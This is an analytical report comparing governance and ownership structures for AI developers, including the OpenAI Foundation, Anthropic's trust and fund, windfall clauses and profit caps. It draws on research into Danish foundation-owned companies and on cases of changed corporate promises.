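Conventional economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people who ultimately control them earn flat fees, gain nothing personally from higher profits and cannot lose their jobs in a takeover. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested this prediction with co-authors since the 1990s. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the others.

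The most detailed evidence on survival and management comes from *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The paper estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for the others.

The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the comparison companies 38, so Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and industry. They also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family businesses, which tend to have patient owners too.

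| Difference at foundation-owned companies | Compared with all companies | Compared with large companies | Compared with family businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of closing or being absorbed in a year | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Senior managers leaving in a year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Part of assets financed by owners' capital, not debt | 11 percentage points more | 8 points more | 6 points more |

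The differences are smaller when foundation-owned companies are compared with family businesses, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having any committed owner. Foundations are not especially forgiving owners. After a year of losses, managers leave foundation-owned companies at about the same rate as other companies, and at a higher rate than family businesses. The events at Novo Nordisk fit that pattern, although the company was still profitable.

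Whether foundation-owned companies are more profitable depends on which companies they are compared with. Thomsen and Hansmann combined 121 Danish foundation-owned companies, most of them unlisted, with more than 1,000 listed Nordic companies. They mainly measured return on assets, a company's yearly profit as a percentage of everything it owns. Foundation-owned companies did better on average than the full sample, but worse when each was matched with the company closest to it in size and industry. Among listed companies alone, the foundation-owned ones did better than their matches, at 10.2% against 6.6%.

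Thomsen and Hansmann found few good matches for the foundation-owned companies. They had to pair the brewer Carlsberg with a much smaller Finnish brewery, and found no convincing match for Novo Nordisk. Their more reliable findings were that foundation-owned companies had steadier profits and slower sales growth.

A larger international comparison, Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025), is more favorable. It covered 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020 and matched those owned by foundations with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets, and that advantage grew after the 2008 financial crisis.

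Thomsen has co-written two studies with opposite findings on stock market listings. Thomsen and Hansmann reported that listed foundation-owned companies were more profitable than unlisted ones, and thought outside shareholders might help by keeping the foundation at a distance. Schröder and Thomsen later found that unlisted companies were more profitable and invested more, and suspected that outside shareholders press for quick results. The evidence therefore gives OpenAI little guidance on whether a listing would help or harm its Foundation's oversight.

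Industrial foundations paid for much of this research. A *Corrigendum* to the 2018 study disclosed grants from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and added that the grant agreements guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom. The 2025 paper has similar funders. Independent replication would be valuable, particularly for the claim that these companies outperform, though the funding does not make the results wrong.

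### Why cause is hard to establish

Foundation ownership could get credit for strengths that a company already had, because founders do not choose it at random. A founder whose business is failing has little to put in a foundation, so companies that become foundation-owned are likely to be unusually strong already. A founder who cares about the long term may also have built a cautious, durable company before creating the foundation.

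The survival figures have a related problem. A founder might typically set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that died young never entered the foundation-owned group. To account for this, Thomsen and colleagues looked only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes early failures, but founders may still have given foundations the companies most likely to last.

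Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection cannot explain everything. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders could have predicted their companies' profits that far ahead. An initial advantage should also fade as competitors catch up, yet they found no sustained decline. This argument is reasonable against luck or good timing, but weaker against advantages such as a famous brand or a careful company culture, which a founder could see and which might last under any owner.

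An ideal experiment would assign foundations to companies at random. Denmark came a little closer to that when a law split a group of savings banks into ordinary stock companies and foundations that held controlling stakes in them. Thomsen and Hansmann recount that some of the banks took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and that critics partly blamed passive owners. A few bank failures in a global crisis prove little about foundations in general. But the case is relevant to OpenAI because no founder had chosen the structure for a company that suited it, and OpenAI's Foundation also came out of a negotiated restructuring.

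### Why the form is rare in the United States

Foundations that owned businesses were once common in the United States. By the 1960s, members of Congress and the Treasury worried that wealthy families were using these foundations to avoid tax. A family could give shares to its own foundation, claim a tax deduction and keep running the company, while the foundation received few dividends and gave little to charity. Officials also feared that foundation managers would focus more on the business than on grants.

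Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which introduced the limits on private foundations' business holdings and the taxes that enforce them. Existing foundations got long transition periods to sell down their stakes. Thomsen and Hansmann write that the rules have virtually eliminated industrial foundations in the United States. According to *Foundation owned firms* (2020), American foundations that own part of a business usually keep their stake below 20% to preserve their tax privileges.

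Hershey's trust escaped because it supports a school and therefore counts as a public charity, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

In 2018 Congress created a narrow exception for companies like Newman's Own, the food business that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may now own a whole business if it meets several conditions:

- The foundation owns all the voting stock and did not buy it.
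- The business pays all its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each year, apart from a reasonable reserve for its own needs.
- Major donors and their families do not direct or work for the business.
- Most of the foundation's directors are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a major donor.

A salad-dressing company can meet these terms, but a frontier AI developer would struggle to. Its investors could not have voting rights, and it would have to hand over profits it wanted to spend on chips. A founder who had donated a large stake could not work there. OpenAI would also fail the last condition, because most of its Foundation's directors sit on the company's board.

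### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

In related research on Danish companies, Thomsen and Hansmann found that businesses were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the company, for example because few people sat on both boards. They suggest that separate foundation directors come to see themselves as owners who must hold the managers to account. This is their most relevant finding for OpenAI, whose Foundation and company boards overlap. Anthropic's trustees have more of this distance than OpenAI's Foundation directors do. Although the finding is about profits, the reasoning applies at least as well to safety.

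The need for capital is a bigger difference. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own earnings. Novo Nordisk could fund research from drug sales, while AI developers depend on outside investors, who can refuse to fund the next round even if they have no votes. A brewery can tolerate slow growth, but an AI developer that grows slowly may lose its influence over the technology, which was a large part of why the company was founded.

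AI also changes much faster than the industries in these studies. Novo Nordisk's foundation took about six months to press for a new chief executive and replace most of the board, even with falling sales and a collapsing share price as warnings. There may be no such warning when an AI model is dangerous, and the developer's share price might even be rising. The OpenAI Foundation can act faster than Novo Nordisk's did, but it has to learn of the danger first.

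The old foundations have been most successful at keeping companies alive and independent, but this may be their least relevant success for an AI developer's mission. Many Danish charters require the foundation to treat the company's survival as its purpose. A foundation that did so would be badly suited to carrying out OpenAI's "stop-and-assist" commitment.

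## How the structures compare on control, payment and permanence

The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses the company's directors, collects its dividends and decides who receives the grants. The AI arrangements divide these powers in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who elects the company's board | Who has the economic claim | What triggers payment | Who chooses recipients | Who can amend the terms | Who can enforce them |
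|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's caps, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, after capped investors | A payout larger than the caps | The nonprofit's board | That board and the affected investors | Attorneys general, nonprofit directors, possibly donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | The Foundation: 26% at closing, since diluted, and a warrant | The Foundation's decision to make a grant | The Foundation's board | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, with notice to California of major changes | Attorneys general and Foundation directors |
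| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Anthropic | Anthropic's decision | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the match | As above | Charities, once they receive the shares | An employee's donation | Each employee | Employees, until they donate | Probably employees or charities, for the match |
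| Anthropic founders' pledges | As above | Each founder, until donating | A founder's decision | Each founder | Each founder | No obvious claimant |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders, as before | An outside recipient | Yearly profit above 0.1% of gross world product | The recipient's managers, or a fixed formula | The company and the recipient together | The recipient |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The same shareholders | Dividends or share sales | Nobody | Shareholders and governments | Shareholders |
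| OpenAI's 5% proposal | The Foundation, as now | A public fund or children's accounts | Undecided | Undecided | Probably Congress | Undecided |
| Sanders's bill | A public commission, with half the votes | A public fund, with 50% | A vote in Congress | Congress | Congress | The federal government |

The OpenAI Foundation holds nearly every power in its row, so the public depends heavily on one board. Anthropic alone holds all the powers over money in the Public Benefit Fund's row.

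### One company, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion

Suppose a company adopts each design when it is worth $1 trillion and is worth $10 trillion ten years later. The next table rests on these assumptions:

- The company issues no new shares apart from those the design requires.
- Its yearly profit is 4% of its value, or $40 billion at first and $400 billion later. Gross world product is $120 trillion.
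- Investors' caps total $269 billion, as in OpenAI's 2023 agreement. The figures for the caps show what the nonprofit would receive if a buyer paid the company's full value and the directors distributed all of it.
- Anthropic's employees and founders have pledged the same percentages as in November 2026, and its board adds the full 2 percentage points to the fund at every step.

| Design | Set aside at $1 trillion | Set aside at $10 trillion | What someone must pay out at $10 trillion |
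|---|---|---|---|
| Profit caps | $731 billion | $9.7 trillion, or $8.3 trillion if the caps rise 20% a year | Nothing until directors approve a payout |
| A 26% stake, as at the OpenAI Foundation | $260 billion | $2.6 trillion | Nothing |
| Anthropic's fund | $50 billion | $1.5 trillion if the steps compound, $4.1 trillion if not | Nothing |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the match | $47 billion | $466 billion | Matching shares worth up to $324 billion, if employees donate |
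| Anthropic founders' pledges | $79 billion | $790 billion | Nothing that a known recipient could claim |
| Windfall clause | Nothing | Nothing | $2.8 billion a year in cash |
| A 5% public fund | $50 billion | $500 billion | Undecided |
| Sanders's fund | $500 billion | $5 trillion | Nothing until Congress votes, then up to $250 billion a year |

The warrant adds nothing to the 26% stake in this example, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Anthropic's fund would have $500 billion at the end if the board never used its power to add shares. Open global investment sets nothing aside, but anyone who invested $1,000 at the start would have $10,000.

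The caps and the windfall clause were both meant for extreme success, but they give opposite results here. Caps limit investors to a multiple of what they put in, so almost all later growth goes to the nonprofit. The windfall clause bases its rates on profit as a share of the world economy. A $400 billion profit is still a small share, so the company would owe 0.7% of it. The 20% rate would not apply until the company was worth about $30 trillion.

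The windfall clause is also the only design that requires the company to pay cash every year. The OpenAI Foundation could hold $2.6 trillion of stock and give away almost nothing, whereas a private foundation with the same stake would have to distribute about $130 billion a year.

Dividends would help some recipients more than others. If the company paid out 1% of its value, or $100 billion, the Foundation would receive $26 billion and Sanders's fund $50 billion. A dividend to Anthropic's fund would stay inside Anthropic, and the founders would keep the dividends on any shares they had pledged but not yet donated.

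The amounts promised, transferred and spent so far are also far apart:

- **Shares promised.** Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company's match account for about $178 billion of stock at the offer price. OpenAI's warrant promises the Foundation an undisclosed number of further shares.
- **Shares transferred.** The OpenAI Foundation owned stock worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. Anthropic has moved $71 billion of shares into its fund, but they have not left the group.
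- **Money received.** The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025 and had paid out several hundred million dollars more by early December 2026. The Public Benefit Fund has one known commitment, of $200 million, and no published record of payments.

### When the controlling body lives off the company's shares

A charity that controls an AI company can slow the company down for the sake of its mission, but it then loses money it could have given away. Suppose the directors in the example hold back a dangerous model and the company's value falls from $10 trillion to $9 trillion. The charity's 26% stake loses $260 billion in value, more than ten times the OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge.

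OpenAI Group's directors have a more personal reason to hesitate before sacrificing profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that these directors also sit on the Foundation's board, where they can steer money to causes they favor, so lower profit would reduce their own influence as philanthropists.

OpenAI Group's rule that safety decisions consider only the mission partly addresses this problem. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, its grant budget should not count in those decisions. But a director could still argue that a richer Foundation would do more for the mission, and outsiders would struggle to tell that argument from ordinary concern about the share price.

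Selling shares would reduce the conflict more reliably. The Foundation could sell half its ordinary stock, invest in other industries and keep full control. The same delay would then cost it $130 billion, but the Foundation would give up half its gains if the company kept growing.

Scholars disagree about what kind of nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation now is. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that own a business for its income from those that own one to make it serve a social purpose. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* uses this distinction, placing OpenAI mainly in the income group since its restructuring and Anthropic in the social-purpose group. Fried and Reiter put OpenAI in the social-purpose group because the Foundation's only legal goal is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

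The legal documents support Fried and Reiter's view, but the Foundation's conduct is harder to classify. The safety committee's requests for delays fit the social-purpose group, while Bret Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaking organization fits the income group. If the other directors adopt Taylor's view, the Foundation could become an income-seeking owner without changing its legal documents.

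Separating the two boards might help, but the evidence on this also conflicts. Thomsen and Hansmann found that Danish companies performed better when fewer people sat on both boards. Fried and Reiter worry that company directors with no seat at the Foundation would feel further from its mission and give it less weight. Both could be right, since separate Foundation directors may supervise the company better while separate company directors care less about the mission. In that case, a split would work only if the Foundation's directors were active and well informed.

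### A trust with votes but no money

The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes Anthropic's governance as set up to handle "extreme events with humanity's interests in mind". The trustees' financial independence supports that description, since they would lose no money if the company's value fell, but their control of the board is weaker than it first appears.

Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust has rights over four of seven board seats and that the general shareholder vote fills the other three. The trust nominates the director for its fourth seat but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are likely to control that committee.

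The trustees can therefore choose only three directors on their own. To dismiss a chief executive whom the other three directors support, they need the vote of the seventh director, whom they cannot replace if the committee refuses. An independent-minded seventh director could still side with the trust and give it a majority, but the trust cannot count on that in a dispute with the founders.

The trust also has no income to hire its own investigators. It can ask Anthropic for information and resources, but the employees who respond report to the executives it supervises. Money alone would not solve this, since even the very rich OpenAI Foundation has no known staff for overseeing OpenAI.

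Outside evaluators could give the trustees another source of information if the evaluators were allowed to report to the trust directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the listing documents to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators inside the company but rules out slowing down unless the whole industry does too. The trustees would have to overcome that position if they wanted Anthropic to slow down alone.

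A shortage of cash would probably not be the first obstacle. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. The cash the company held in June and the $117 billion it kept from its November share sales would cover about three and a half years of commitments at that rate, before counting revenue, wages and other spending. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

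Suppliers could also pressure Anthropic without voting. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, all in nonvoting shares. Supply contracts govern when Anthropic may draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner notes that suppliers having these rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure the company.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The trust has not publicly faced such a test. Its lack of a stake makes it more likely to favor public benefit then, but the founders' influence over the seventh seat makes it less certain to prevail.

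### Promises that can bend

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that the public benefit corporation form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The same could be said of most of the promises in the first table. Some flexibility is necessary because nobody in 2019 knew what AI would cost, how many companies would compete or who would need help. Anthropic's fund could switch from research grants to cash payments in a week if many people suddenly lost their jobs, but it could also stop providing either.

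Companies have already changed several important promises, often when they needed capital or faced strong competition.

| Promise | What happened | Main pressure | Who had to accept the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI operates as a nonprofit | It created a capped-profit business in 2019 | The cost of competing with Google | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI's investors have capped returns | Microsoft's cap was set to rise 20% a year from 2025, and all caps ended that October | Investors' conditions for new money | The nonprofit's board, investors and two attorneys general |
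| OpenAI's nonprofit controls the business | OpenAI proposed to end this in 2024 but backed down | The same investors | Two attorneys general, who resisted |
| xAI has a public benefit purpose | It ended that status by May 2024 | Not known | Its owners |
| Anthropic pauses work on a model it considers dangerous | In February 2026 it said it would not do so if a rival had released a comparable model | Competition | Anthropic |
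| Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of directors | The trust kept this right in the 2026 listing, but founders and employees can together overrule it | Preparing for public shareholders | The board and stockholders |

The 2025 change to the caps shows how directly investors can set terms. Fried and Reiter cite a Reuters report that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped business with an uncapped corporation. Nonprofit control is the clearest case of a promise that survived. OpenAI reversed course and kept it because the company needed the agreement of officials who gained nothing from the investment.

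These cases suggest that a promise lasts longer when changing it requires the consent of someone who would not profit from the change. A high voting threshold is much weaker protection if all the voters would benefit. The evidence comes from only a few companies, and not every change was a betrayal. If OpenAI had refused to create a business in 2019, its nonprofit would probably have stayed small and would not now own stock worth almost $200 billion.

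Even a contract with an outsider can weaken over time. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose directors chose their own successors and had the power to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter describe two decades of private disagreements and then a public fight in 2021, when the directors announced they would not renew the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner.

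Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, and former directors are challenging the changes in court.

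The independent board had lasted 25 years, much longer than OpenAI's caps. But the company's new owner emptied it by changing the bylaws, without having to renounce the social mission. AI companies could similarly weaken a trust or foundation through rules on who may serve, how long they stay or what information they receive.

One compromise is to let a company change a promise if it pays an independent body. Public Citizen argued that independent charities should receive at least $30 billion for the loss of nonprofit control at OpenAI, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Public Citizen cited as a precedent the health insurer Blue Cross of California, whose conversion in the 1990s produced more than $3.2 billion for charity.

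Requiring a company to pay to get out of a promise works fairly well when the promise is to share money, because the public can be compensated in cash. It works badly for a promise not to release a dangerous model, because the people harmed might far outnumber the charity's beneficiaries and no payment could undo a catastrophe.

### Whether mission guardians do too little or too much

Much recent legal scholarship on AI companies examines whether people appointed to protect a mission can resist investors. A 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. It focuses especially on employees who own stock, because a company cannot easily work without them.

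Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. Guardians choose their own successors, investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can design a reliable incentive for serving humanity. Fried and Reiter think the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed or endangered investors and also set back their own missions. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left after Sam Altman returned.

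Their argument is a useful reason not to judge a structure only by how much power it gives the mission's protectors. But it is based on two companies, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The OpenAI case is also ambiguous, because investors who kept their stakes became much richer after 2023, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been safer if the board had left Altman in place.

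The disagreement about the near future is narrower. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023, because the company chose new people, its rivals have caught up and its engineers can leave. They think these directors may well put profit or growth first. The changes to promises since 2023 fit that prediction better than they fit the fear that directors will act recklessly.

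They also think Anthropic's "failsafe", the stockholder vote that could override the trust, sensibly protects investors but makes the trust less able to protect the public. Their paper appeared in May 2026, before the listing gave the founders a majority of the general vote, so the failsafe probably protects investors less now.

Another dispute is about what the OpenAI directors' duty to put safety first covers. Not For Private Gain raises concerns about gaps such as lobbying. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects, which could let directors ignore profit across much of the business. They note that the attorneys general count everything members of the Foundation's safety committee do or decide as a safety and security issue. On that reading, the committee can widen the duty by taking up a question, so the duty's scope depends partly on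 how assertive the members are.

Other scholars are less confident in company structure. In teaching slides on corporate AI law, Gadinis (2026) observes that leading AI developers have converged on the public benefit corporation, but that the form only distributes authority over safety decisions without determining what those decisions should be. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that courts examine how a board made its most consequential AI decisions, much as they already examine the sale of a company. Judges would then not have to decide whether a model was safe.

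Fan and Nguyen, who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, want corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. Given OpenAI's experience in July 2026, such a law would need rules on the committee's information and staff as well as its membership.

A structure that a company adopts voluntarily binds only that company. Fried and Reiter warn that when guardians at one or two companies turn down a profitable but dangerous project, rivals without guardians will take it up. A law could impose the same safety duties on those rivals, including companies that have abandoned the public benefit form, as xAI did.
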